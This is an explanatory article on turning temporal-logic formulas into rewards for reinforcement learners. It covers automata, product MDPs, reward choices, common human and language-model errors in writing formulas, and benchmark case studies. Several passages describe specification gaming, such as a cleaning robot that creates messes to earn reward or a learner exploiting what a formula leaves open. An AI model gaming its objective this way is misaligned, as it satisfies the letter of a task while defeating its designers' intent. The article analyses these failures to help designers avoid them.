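# How small changes to a temporal-logic specification alter what a reinforcement learner does

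## How a temporal-logic formula becomes a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Usually a person writes the rule that assigns the rewards. Over the past decade or so, researchers have also tried having the designer write a temporal-logic formula, which software turns into a reward. Temporal logic adds operators for time, such as "eventually" and "always", to ordinary true-or-false logic.

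The learned behaviour should depend on what the formula means, but it can also depend on what seem like implementation details, such as how the designer phrased the formula, which state machine a compiler built from it, and when the reward arrives. Specification sensitivity is how much the learned behaviour changes when someone changes the formula's meaning, or only its form. "Specification" here means the formula and the labels it refers to.

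### Environments, policies and rewards

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. For a robot on a grid, the state is the cell it occupies, the actions are moves in four directions, and a slippery floor makes the outcome of a move uncertain. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

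A policy assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. Following a policy produces a run, which is a sequence of states and actions. The learner has no access to the transition probabilities, so it must learn from runs it collects by resetting a simulator or a real robot and stepping it forward.

A reward function attaches a number to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a run. Where runs have no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps the sum finite by shrinking later rewards. The learner then looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

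$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

### Why designers turned to formulas

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of writing rewards by hand to combining two jobs, stating what the agent should accomplish and choosing signals that will help it learn. For example, to train a warehouse robot to deliver boxes without collisions, a designer has to choose a reward for each delivery and a penalty for each collision, and the ratio between them affects what the robot does.

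Sometimes no penalty for bad states makes a learner choose the action the designer wants. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which an agent should reach a goal without touching a bad state, such as a wall. One action passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The other avoids bad states on the way to the goal, except that with slip probability p the agent lands in a bad state and stays there forever. The designer wants the highest chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state, so the second action is right for every p below 1. Suppose the discount is 0.8, the reward for the goal is 1, and each step in a bad state incurs a penalty r. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the second action optimal, but at p = 0.3 no penalty does. The first action incurs the penalty once,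 while a stuck agent incurs it at every step, which at this discount adds up to five penalties. From p = 0.2 upwards, the second action therefore has at least as much expected penalty as the first, so raising r cannot help. Maximising the chance of satisfying the formula "not bad until goal" leads to the second action for every p below 1.

A learner can also collect rewards in unintended ways. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, repeat a standard example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it clears and so may learn to make messes first. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) calls this sort of behaviour "specification gaming" and gives it as the reason for adopting temporal logic. A tester can also check a finished policy against a formula separately from the training, as Alur, Bansal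 and colleagues observe in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

### Labels and temporal operators

A formula mentions atomic propositions rather than grid cells or joint angles. These are simple facts, such as "goal" or "hazard", that are true or false at each step. A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions true there, so a run of states becomes a run of labels. For instance, the benchmark that Guo, İşik and colleagues describe in *SpecRLBench* (2026) labels states in a navigation task by checking where the robot is relative to coloured regions. A formula can refer to events in the environment only through these labels, as Bacchiani points out in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026). For example, no formula can forbid breaking a vase unless a proposition represents a broken vase.

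Four operators do most of the work. The letters φ and ψ stand for any formula, and ¬ means "not".

- Next, Xφ: there is a following step and φ holds at it. "X green" requires the light to be green one step from now.
- Eventually, Fφ: φ holds now or at some later step. "F goal" requires the robot to reach the goal at some point.
- Always, Gφ: φ holds now and at every later step. "G ¬hazard" forbids the hazard throughout.
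- Until, φ U ψ: ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that. "¬door U key" keeps the robot away from the door until it has the key.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, applies these operators to runs that never end. LTLf is its version for finite runs, which De Giacomo and Vardi define formally in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The syntax is identical, but a finite run has a last step, at which every "next" formula is false, so several familiar LTL formulas change meaning. Most training uses episodes of bounded length, so the choice between the two logics comes up early.

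*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for measured quantities. Its basic statements compare a real-valued signal with a threshold, and its temporal operators have time windows. In one of the paper's examples, the absolute value of a signal must always be below 6, and within 600 time units of a trigger it must drop below 1 and stay there for at least 300 time units.

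### One formula from labels to policy

Researchers can turn a formula such as F goal ∧ G ¬hazard ("eventually goal and always not hazard") into a policy in four steps. They translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, attach rewards to the combination, and run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Alur and colleagues call this the natural approach and find it in most papers on the subject. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) still sets up its problem this way.

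An automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the labels of a run one at a time and changes state accordingly. The one for this formula needs three states, which we can call "pending", "reached" and "failed", and it starts in pending. A label containing hazard moves it from pending or reached to failed, even if the label also contains goal. A label containing goal but not hazard moves it from pending to reached. Otherwise the state doesn't change, so the automaton never leaves failed. A finite run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton ends in reached, and an infinite run satisfies it when the automaton enters reached and never leaves.

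Suppose a robot's labels over five steps are nothing, nothing, goal, nothing, hazard. The automaton's states are then pending, pending, reached, reached, failed. If the episode had stopped one step earlier, the robot would have succeeded.

Each state also corresponds to the part of the task that remains. In the pending state the whole formula remains, and in reached only G ¬hazard does. In failed the remaining formula is "false", which no future can satisfy. Some software works with these remaining formulas directly, rewriting the formula after every label, a technique called progression. Bacchiani uses it instead of a ready-made automaton.

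The second step is necessary because an ordinary reward depends only on the present state and action, while success on this task depends on the past. A robot in an empty cell may or may not have already visited the goal, and its position alone is not enough to tell. The solution is to run the environment and the automaton side by side and treat the pair of their states as a single state in a combined system called the product. A grid of 100 cells and a three-state automaton give at most 300 product states. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines the product so that an ordinary move from (s, q) to (s′, q′) has the environment's probability of moving from s to s′ if the automaton goes from q to q′ on reading the label of s′, and probability zero otherwise. The automaton has to read the label of the cell where the robot lands because,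 on a slippery floor, that may not be the cell it aimed for.

After this step, the reward depends only on the current state, as *Do It for HER* (2026) explains for LTLf tasks, so standard algorithms apply. The learner still doesn't need transition probabilities, because software can simulate the product by stepping the original simulator and updating the automaton alongside it. STL formulas contain deadlines, so the environment's state and the automaton's state are not enough. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) adds a clock, so each product state also includes the elapsed time.

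The next step is to choose a reward. The simplest is a sparse acceptance reward, which is given after a fixed number of steps H and is 1 if the automaton is in the state *reached* and 0 otherwise. Its expected value equals the satisfaction probability, the chance that a run of the policy satisfies the formula. A policy that maximises the expected reward therefore maximises the satisfaction probability, which Jothimurugan and colleagues state as a general result for tasks with a finite horizon. Discounting does not change which policies are optimal, because every successful run receives its reward at the same step.

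An untrained learner almost never receives this naive reward. In an earlier overview, also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Bansal attributes the reward's poor performance to this and notes that most algorithms add intermediate rewards, a technique called shaping. A typical shaping reward penalises distance from the goal at every step.

The final step is to run a common learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for each product state and action. If the horizon is finite, it keeps a separate entry for each time step too. After every move, it shifts the relevant entry towards the reward just received plus the highest entry for the next state. The policy then takes the action with the highest entry. Because pending and reached have separate entries, the robot can behave differently in the same cell before and after visiting the goal. It may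 risk a slippery corridor beside the hazard on the way to the goal and stay well away from that corridor afterwards.

### Where the form of a specification can matter

The first step is to write the formula. Moving one bracket turns the running formula into F(goal ∧ G ¬hazard), which requires the robot to be at the goal at some moment and to avoid the hazard from then on. The robot may now enter the hazard before that moment. This edit changes the formula's meaning, so a change in the policy is unsurprising, although the designer may not have noticed making the edit.

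Other changes leave the formula's meaning the same. One formula can have several correct automata, with different numbers of states or different rules for accepting a run, and the learner's table and rewards are built on whichever one the software produces. The type of automaton can affect whether those rewards lead to an optimal policy. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), early work derived rewards from one type, the Rabin automaton, but researchers moved to other types after later work proved that for some environments and tasks no reward of that kind leads to an optimal policy.

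A designer can reward a run according to the margin by which it satisfies the formula, instead of giving 1 or 0, but the reward then depends on the units in which each condition is written. Li and colleagues give the example "eventually s is below 10" for a run in which s takes the values 11 and 5. The best margin is 10 − 5, so the score is 5. If the condition is written as "2s is below 20", exactly the same runs satisfy it, but the score is 10. In a formula with several clauses, rescaling one of them can change which clause dominates the reward.

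Changing the horizon or the discount can change which policy is optimal, even when the formula stays fixed. Jothimurugan and colleagues use an MDP with two actions. Action a₁ reaches the target at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise never reaches it. Action a₂ leads to a waiting state from which the agent reaches the target with a small probability ε at each step. Under "eventually target" on infinite runs, a₂ is better because it satisfies the formula with probability 1, against 0.5 for a₁. But if the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the target, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, their formulas give an expected return of 4.5 for a₁ and about 0.74 for a₂, so the learner should take a₁. The optimal action depends on the horizon even under the sparse acceptance reward, which is faithful to the finite task. With the same ε, a₂ succeeds with probability 0.39 within 50 steps, which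 makes a₁ better, and 0.63 within 100 steps, which makes a₂ better.

For infinite runs, choosing a better γ does not always solve the problem. Alur and colleagues proved that for some reachability tasks, no discounted reward fixed in advance has the right optimal policy under every possible set of transition probabilities. Changing the state space, as the product does, avoids part of this problem, but the known methods then need a discount factor close enough to 1, and how close depends on probabilities the learner does not know.

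The last place is the input to a neural network. Some systems train one formula-conditioned policy, which takes a formula as input and is meant to carry it out without retraining. The methods that Guo and colleagues compare encode the formula as a syntax tree, an automaton or a sequence of subgoals, and their success rates fell on formulas unlike those in training. A syntax tree records how a formula is written, so two ways of writing the same task can give the network two different inputs.

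### Equivalence, entailment and three meanings of "robust"

Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same runs satisfy both. "Always not hazard" and "not eventually hazard" are equivalent, since De Giacomo and Vardi define the first as shorthand for the second. One formula entails another if every run that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The running formula entails ¬hazard U goal, because a run that reaches the goal and never meets a hazard met none on the way. The until formula does not entail the running formula, because it permits a hazard at the moment the run reaches the goal or afterward. Their automata differ in only two moves. Under the until formula, no move leads out of the "reached" state, and a label with both goal and hazard counts as success.

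These definitions cover all conceivable runs, but a learner encounters only the runs its environment can produce. If every episode ends when the learner reaches the goal, and no cell is both goal and hazard, the two formulas accept the same runs in practice, so the edit does not change which policies are optimal. If episodes continue after the learner reaches the goal, the edit may have a large effect on which policies are optimal.

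The word "robust" has three easily confused uses in this literature. In work on STL and related logics, the robustness score of a run measures how far the run is from violating the formula, or from satisfying it. The 5 in the example from Li and colleagues is such a score, and it applies only to one run and one formula.

Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if a policy optimized for a slightly inaccurate model of the environment still performs nearly optimally in the real one. Formally, for every environment and every tolerance ε, there must be a margin δ such that whenever a model's transition probabilities are within δ of the true ones, a policy that is optimal in the model comes within ε of the best achievable value in the real environment. Discounted rewards have this property, but LTL formulas in general do not. Even "always safe" lacks it on infinite runs, because an action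 that is safe with probability 1 at each step is hard to distinguish in the data from one that is safe with probability 0.9999, yet repeating them forever satisfies the formula with probability 1 and 0, respectively.

Tolerance of changes to the formula is separate from a run's robustness score, and is the subject from here on. A run can score very well under a formula even if the slightest rewording would lead the learner to behave differently. Some edits should change behaviour, such as deleting "always not hazard". The worrying cases are when behaviour changes although the formula's meaning did not, or changes far more than the designer expected from a small edit. Direct measurements are scarce, partly because, as Guo and colleagues note, most methods train a policy for one fixed formula.

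### What the formula leaves open

A learner can still find unintended solutions when a formula replaces the reward, because it optimises a reward derived from the formula and can do anything the formula does not exclude. A robot that makes messes to clean them up fully satisfies the requirement "whenever there is a mess, there is eventually no mess". Similarly, F goal ∧ G ¬hazard does not specify a speed or a route, and it does not cover anything without a label.

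Bacchiani gives an example on FrozenLake, a standard grid world in which the agent must cross ice without falling into holes. The formula's three clauses require the agent to reach the goal eventually, never enter a hole, and, if the proposition "act" ever becomes true, make "reset" true at that step or later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through a cell labelled "act" and later through a cell labelled "reset". The other avoids "act" altogether, so the last clause holds trivially. Both paths satisfy the formula with probability 1 and earn the same return, so chance in exploration and tie-breaking can decide which one the agent learns. A designer who wants the agent to perform the reset has to require it in the formula, for example by adding the clause "eventually act".

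## Writing a formula that means what was intended

Software that turns a formula into a reward cannot check whether the formula matches what the designer had in mind. If it doesn't, the learner trains on the wrong task and can earn a perfect score without doing what the designer intended. Experts miss such mistakes too. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) describe a research talk on robot planning in which the speaker, a roboticist, made an error while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed. The incident prompted their survey of how people misunderstand LTL.

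### Small edits that change the task

Swapping two operators can turn a patrol task into a parking task. "Always eventually charger", or GF charger, requires the robot to keep returning to the charger forever. "Eventually always charger", or FG charger, requires it to settle at the charger at some point and never leave. A robot that shuttles endlessly between the charger and a door satisfies the first formula but not the second.

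On finite runs, however, the two formulas are equivalent. Both hold exactly when the robot is at the charger at the last step, because at that step "eventually" and "always" have only one step left to cover. So if a designer writes GF charger for a patrol robot and trains it in finite episodes, the robot can satisfy the formula by being at the charger only at the last step. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, includes this pair in a set of questions about which equations hold on finite runs. Students taking a course that used LTLf got about 7% of the set wrong. Attendees of a research symposium on finite-run logics, working under time pressure, got 21% wrong.

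Confusing "if" with "and" can make a task too hard or too easy. The FrozenLake clause about resetting is G(act → F reset). Replacing the arrow with "and" gives G(act ∧ F reset), which requires "act" to be true at every step, so an agent that never enters the "act" cell now fails. Under "eventually", writing "if" instead of "and" makes the task trivial. The formula F(dock ∧ open) requires the robot to be at the dock with its gripper open at some moment. But F(dock → open) holds as soon as the robot is away from the dock, because an implication with a false condition is true. A robot that starts away from the dock satisfies it without moving.

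Brackets matter for the same reason. By the usual precedence rules, G act → F reset means "if act is always true, then reset is eventually true", and any run with a single step outside the "act" cell satisfies that. Leaving out the G also weakens the clause. The formula act → F reset applies only at the first step, so an agent that starts outside the "act" cell satisfies it whatever it does afterwards.

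Because every "next" formula is false at the last step of a finite run, some formulas become impossible to satisfy. In LTL, G X red requires the red light to be on from the second step onwards, but no finite run satisfies it, so a learner with a sparse acceptance reward would never receive any reward. A less obvious case from the finite-run survey is G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), which requires every red step to be followed by a step without red and then another red step. Each red step requires a later one, so a finite run can satisfy the formula only if red never comes on. Seven answers in the survey missed this, including one that gave the minimum length of a satisfying run as three steps.

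LTLf also has a "weak next", which is true at the last step, but using it everywhere can introduce other errors. When one class was asked for a formula in which blue is on at the first step, off at the second, and alternates from then on, eight students wrote a weak-next formula that also accepts a run with a single blue step.

Some textbook rewrites also fail on finite runs. In LTL, "not next a" and "next not a" are equivalent, but at the last step of a finite run the first is true and the second false, so simplifying a formula by an LTL rule may change the task. In *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, Bauer and Haslum study a different reading of finite runs, in which the last state repeats forever, and show that it keeps all the equivalences of ordinary LTL. G X red becomes satisfiable again under this reading.

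### A worked example: until against eventually-plus-always

The formulas ¬hazard U goal and F goal ∧ G ¬hazard both sound like "get to the goal safely". Suppose an agent can take either of two routes, and the episode continues after it reaches the goal.

- Route A always reaches the goal without touching the hazard, but the agent then drifts into the hazard.
- Route B touches the hazard before the goal with probability 0.1. Otherwise the agent reaches the goal and stays safe for good.

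Route A produces runs with labels like "nothing, goal, hazard". The until formula permits a hazard after the goal and the conjunction does not, so route A scores 1 under the until formula and 0 under the conjunction. On route B, a tenth of the runs hit an early hazard and violate both formulas, while the rest avoid hazards and satisfy both, so route B scores 0.9 under either formula.

A learner that maximises satisfaction probability therefore takes route A under the until formula and route B under the conjunction. The table adds a third behaviour, standing still in a safe cell, and a third formula, which uses "weak until" (W). Weak until can hold even if the goal is never reached, provided that the hazard never occurs.

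| Behaviour | ¬hazard U goal | F goal ∧ G ¬hazard | ¬hazard W goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Route B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A designer who writes "weak until" but means "until" may end up with a robot that never moves, because standing still is then as good as taking route A.

In this environment, writing the until formula when the stricter conjunction was intended does much more harm than the reverse. If the designer wanted lasting safety but wrote the until formula, the agent takes route A and achieves the real aim with probability 0, although route B would achieve it with probability 0.9. Every training run on route A earns full reward, so the learning curve doesn't reveal the problem. If the designer only cared about safety up to the goal but wrote the conjunction, the agent takes route B and succeeds with probability 0.9 instead of 1.

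The flip depends on the environment as well as on the edit, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose the agent on route A drifts into the hazard with probability d instead of always. Route A then scores 1 − d under the conjunction and remains the best choice while d is below 0.1. The edit therefore leaves the best policy unchanged at d = 0.09 but switches it to the other route at d = 0.11. Mixing the routes at random does not make the switch gradual, because a mixture's score is the weighted average of the two routes' scores and never exceeds the higher one.

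### Goals that hold only for a moment

Like the until formula, robot benchmarks often define success as something that has to happen once. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, October 2026) showed how much this can matter. SPECOLA is a tool that checks the runs of simulated robots against STL formulas. One test used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The robot had to put two mugs on two plates. The benchmark counts a run as a success at the first moment when each mug touches its plate and is close enough to the centre.

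OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 47 of 50 runs. Mensah and Kress-Gazit repeated those 47 runs exactly, then let the policy act for one more second and checked whether the goal held throughout that second. It held in only 16. In one run, the mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again by 26.5 mm. Adding "and keep it there for a second" to the definition of success would lower the success rate from 94% to 32%. Some of the other 31 runs may have ended well if the robot had had more time. The policy was the same in both tests, so the drop shows how much the success rate depends on the definition. A policy trained on the stricter definition might do much better.

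Thresholds can also lower a policy's score. On the same two-mug task, another policy, π0.5, failed five of its 50 runs, each by less than 4 mm, although both mugs were resting on their plates in all five. A person reading the instruction would probably count those runs as successes, which would raise the policy's success rate from 90% to 100%. In a task that involved putting a chocolate pudding in a basket, one run passed by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, although both puddings ended up just inside the basket.

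Time bounds matter as much for safety rules. When the robot had to turn on a stove, Mensah and Kress-Gazit first required every contact force on it to stay below 140 newtons, a limit from a technical specification for robots that work near people. OpenVLA-OFT broke this rule in 42 of its 49 successful runs, always while pressing the stove button. They then allowed brief presses by requiring the force to stay below 280 newtons and, whenever it exceeded 140, to drop back below that limit within half a second. Under this rule, the same 49 runs contained 15 violations, and the count for π0.5 fell from 47 to 12 out of 50. A learner trained under the first rule would have to find a gentler way to press the button, whereas the second rule would allow a short, hard press.

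### How often people write or read a formula wrongly

The survey by Greenman and colleagues gives the most direct figures for LTL. They ran it in four rounds over two years, with students in an applied logic course at a US university and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Most questions were about very simple systems, such as a panel with red, green and blue lights. Depending on the question, participants described a formula in English, wrote a formula to match an English sentence, or judged whether a given run satisfied a given formula.

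Writing was much harder than reading. In the second round, with 57 students, 47% of the written formulas were wrong, against 23% of the English descriptions. The researchers got 28% of the formulas and 15% of the descriptions wrong. The graders compared meanings, so an unusual but equivalent formula counted as correct. The most frequent writing error was a missing "always", which occurred at least once on every writing question. When reading, about half of the students mistook "until" for weak until, the confusion that makes standing still acceptable in the two-route example.

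Some wrong answers came from ambiguous English. By "Blue will turn on", the survey's designers meant that blue is on now or later, but some students wrote a formula in which blue starts off and then comes on. Both readings are sensible, and anyone who starts from an English requirement has to choose between them. Another common wrong answer was G(red) U ¬red, for a red light that stays on until it goes off. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, apparently by mistake. Under the standard definition of until, it holds whenever the red light is off at the first step, because G(red) then doesn't have to hold at all.

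People who know the logic make fewer mistakes, but they still make many. In the later finite-run survey, the students on the course that used LTLf got 21% of their formulas wrong one year and 25% the next, and the symposium attendees got 34% wrong. Beginners in a course on embedded systems got about two thirds wrong. Fourteen people made the same mistake with "red is on exactly once". They wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires a red step with no red after it but doesn't limit how often red comes on before that. If "red" stood for opening a valve, a learner could open it ten times and still satisfy the formula.

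A designer checking a formula before training has to decide whether every run that satisfies it does what the designer wants, which is harder than checking whether one particular run satisfies it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this directly by showing 62 people, some of them experts in formal methods, the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL formula that constrained the blue team. Participants had to say whether every plan allowed by the formula would win, some allowed plan would lose, or no plan could meet the formula.

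Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could have expected to score 50%. Participants tended to give that answer, and were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that they looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That habit is particularly risky with a learner, which may find one of the losing plans.

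Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred the English. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but the correlation was weak. The 13 participants most familiar with the field were highly confident in their answers, and no less confident when they were wrong.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to fix this by having people work through examples. Each of their 55 participants judged ten formulas, this time with only two possible answers. One group just answered. The other two had to draw three winning runs before calling a formula valid, or one losing run before calling it invalid, and for one of these groups software checked that the runs obeyed the formula. Accuracy was 62% in the first group and 66% and 67% in the other two, with no significant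 difference between them. Overall accuracy was 65%, which is not directly comparable with the earlier 45% because guessing alone would give 50% here and the formulas and games also differed.

These studies counted wrong formulas and wrong judgements, but none of them trained a learner. Whether a wrong formula would have produced a wrong policy depends on features of the environment, such as the drift probability in the two-route example.

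### Translating instructions into formulas

Designers can also ask a language model to write the formula, but how good the results look depends on the scoring. Comparing the model's formula with a reference character by character rejects ¬F hazard when the reference is the equivalent G ¬hazard. Scores for partial overlap can rate a wrong formula highly, since a formula with F in place of G differs from the reference by a single letter. In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues trained a model to translate English into STL and reported exact-match accuracies of 68.4% and 59.9% on two datasets. They added human ratings because such metrics can miss formulas that are written differently but mean the same thing.

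Fang and colleagues give examples of errors from an earlier fine-tuned model, and these look much like the human ones. One instruction required a signal to remain below 0.3 from one to three time units after a trigger. The model wrote "eventually" for that window, so a momentary dip below 0.3 would satisfy the formula. Another instruction required the temperature to rise above 30°C at some point between the second and fourth hours. The model added a clause requiring it to stay above 30°C for that whole period. Fang and colleagues classify this error as redundancy, but the extra clause changes the task. A heating controller trained on the formula would have to keep the temperature above 30°C for two hours.

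Checking logical equivalence avoids both scoring problems, and for LTL, free software such as the Spot library can do it automatically. It also shows that well-formed formulas often don't mean what was intended. In *LTLGuard* (2026), adding grammar constraints and relevant examples to a small open model, Mistral-7B, raised the share of outputs that were well-formed LTL from 10% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% were equivalent to the intended formula. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also scores syntax and equivalence separately, and treats equivalence as the main measure.

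Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested larger models on a harder set. They randomly generated 897 distinct formulas, added equivalent rewrites of many of them, and described each in English once literally and in three paraphrases by different language models. This gave 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, produced an equivalent formula for 67.7% of the sentences, or 69.0% when the prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-5.5 reached 62.8% without examples and 66.8% with them. Stronger models have come out since. Random formulas include convoluted requirements that few designers would want, so the figures do not apply directly to ordinary tasks.

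Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. The strongest predictor of failure was the size of the smallest automaton that Spot could build for the formula. The length of the English sentence mattered little once the other measures were taken into account, so even a short instruction can be easy to get wrong if its meaning is complex. Bayat and colleagues also turned the formulas into navigation instructions for a robot among coloured regions, and Claude Opus 4.7 got only 48.4% of these right. When it was right and their software supported the formula, the software found a working controller 97.3% of the time, and every controller it found satisfied its formula.

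The paraphrases were unreliable, even though the models that wrote them were instructed to preserve the exact meaning. Bayat and colleagues inspected the sentences that no model could translate, then rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases. The corrections raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points, so some of the apparent translation errors were due to faulty paraphrases.

An equivalence check needs a reference formula that uses the same propositions as the formula being checked. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) covers a richer logic for several agents. A correct translation there may name its propositions differently from the reference, so the paper checks for exact matches first and then uses language models as judges. Equivalence is also stricter than reinforcement learning requires, because two formulas may differ only on runs that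 the learner's environment never produces.

Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, measured how often a robot succeeds when it acts on a translated formula. In STeP, a vision-language model reads an instruction and writes an STL formula using a fixed list of predicates. A planner and a controller then carry it out without reinforcement learning. The researchers tested STeP on LIBERO and on LIBERO-PRO, a variant that alters the tasks. It succeeded 87% of the time on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, 92% on its Object tasks and 76% on its Goal tasks. With altered instructions, those rates fell to 69%, 89% and 16%.

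Torshizi and colleagues think success fell on the Goal tasks because the new wording can change the goal predicate, for example from opening something to turning something on. They call this rephrasing, but the altered instructions change the target object or the goal, so the correct formula changes too. The drop to 16% therefore shows that STeP handled a different object much better than a different kind of action, not that it is sensitive to paraphrase. The learned policies in the comparison did far worse, with success rates of 0% or 1% on all three groups.

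### Choosing between formulas by judging runs

Bayat and colleagues' system translates the formula back into English and asks the user to approve it before building a controller. They have not yet measured how many errors this catches. There is some reason to doubt that it catches many, since Siu and colleagues found that an English version of a formula did not help their participants spot the plans the formula wrongly allowed.

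People seem to be better at judging single runs than at writing formulas. In the finite-run survey by Greenman and colleagues, the students who knew LTLf wrote more than a fifth of their formulas incorrectly but made mistakes on only 2% to 3% of the questions about whether a given run satisfied a given formula. A user who only has to say whether a run is acceptable does not need to read the formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which software picks runs on which candidate LTLf formulas disagree, the user labels them, and each label eliminates every candidate that conflicts with it. Prasad, Austen and colleagues apply a similar idea in a tool called pick, which helps a user choose between plausible formal versions of an English description. They try to limit the number of questions because a long series tires people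 and leads to errors.

In the two-route example, the software could settle which formula the user meant with one question, by showing a run in which the robot reaches the goal and later enters the hazard and asking whether that is acceptable. If the user says no, the until formula is ruled out and the conjunction stays. Hurley and colleagues found little benefit in having people invent their own runs, but their participants had to think of the revealing case themselves. Here the software finds it by comparing the two formulas, which works only if both are on the list of candidates. If every candidate allows the robot to enter the hazard after the goal, the user may never see such a run.

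## Choosing the automaton

Designers usually leave the choice of automaton to a compiler, and different compilers can produce different automata from the same formula. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) compares the output of two tools, Spot and Owl, on the same randomly generated LTL formulas. For one formula, Spot's automaton had 26 states and Owl's had 14. For another, Spot's had 24 and Owl's had 41. The two automata for each formula accept the same runs. But the learner works in the product, where the automaton's states and moves become part of its problem, so one correct automaton can make that problem much harder than another.

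### Why infinite runs lead to guessing

An automaton can accept or reject a finite run by its final state, but an infinite run has no final state and needs a different rule. The simplest is the Büchi condition, which marks some moves as accepting and accepts a run if the run contains infinitely many accepting moves. For GF charger ("keep returning to the charger"), the automaton needs only one state, which loops on every label. The loop is accepting when the label contains "charger". Rewarding each accepting move then encourages the right behaviour.

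FG charger ("settle at the charger for good") is harder. No deterministic automaton, meaning one with a single possible move for each state and label, can express it with a Büchi condition. Suppose one could. A robot that never leaves the charger satisfies the formula, so the automaton makes an accepting move after some number of steps. Now suppose the robot leaves for one step and comes back. If it then stayed forever, it would still satisfy the formula, so the automaton must eventually make another accepting move. The robot can leave again after that move and repeat this cycle forever. The automaton then makes infinitely many accepting moves and accepts the run, although the robot violates the formula by leaving the charger infinitely often.

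One solution is to use a richer acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of state sets and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. This keeps the automaton deterministic, but "only finitely often" is difficult to turn into a reward, which is why early methods based on Rabin automata had the problem described above.

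The other solution is a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several moves for the same label. For FG charger, it needs a "waiting" state and a "settled" state. When the robot is at the charger, the automaton can stay in waiting or jump to settled. In settled, every step at the charger is an accepting move, and any step elsewhere ends the run in failure. The automaton accepts a run if some sequence of choices succeeds, so a jump amounts to a guess that the robot will never leave again.

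During training, the learner usually has to make these guesses as the run unfolds. The product gets extra actions, so at the charger the policy chooses both a movement and whether the automaton jumps. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) sets up its product this way. An agent can therefore behave perfectly in the environment and still earn no reward because it guessed badly.

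### When the learner can make the guesses

This arrangement is safe only if good guesses don't require knowledge of the future. Hahn and colleagues give an extreme example of an automaton that reads infinite sequences of the letters a and b and has to guess each letter before reading it. It accepts every sequence, because for each one, some series of guesses is correct. But if the environment picks each letter by tossing a fair coin, the chance of guessing the first n letters correctly is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The product therefore succeeds with probability 0, even though every run satisfies the task.

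*On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives a milder case. Its automaton accepts two sequences, "a forever" and "a once, then b forever", but must commit to one of them at the first step. The environment produces one sequence with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Every run satisfies the task, but the highest success probability in the product is 2/3, achieved by choosing the likelier sequence.

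Hahn and colleagues define the automata that avoid this problem by comparing two probabilities. For an environment M and an automaton A, let P_sem(M, A) be the highest probability with which any policy produces a run that A accepts, when A can make its guesses with hindsight. Let P_syn(M, A) be the highest probability of success in the product, where the policy has to make the guesses as it goes. The second can never exceed the first. The automaton is good for MDPs if

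$$P_{\text{syn}}(M, A) = P_{\text{sem}}(M, A) \quad \text{for every finite MDP } M.$$

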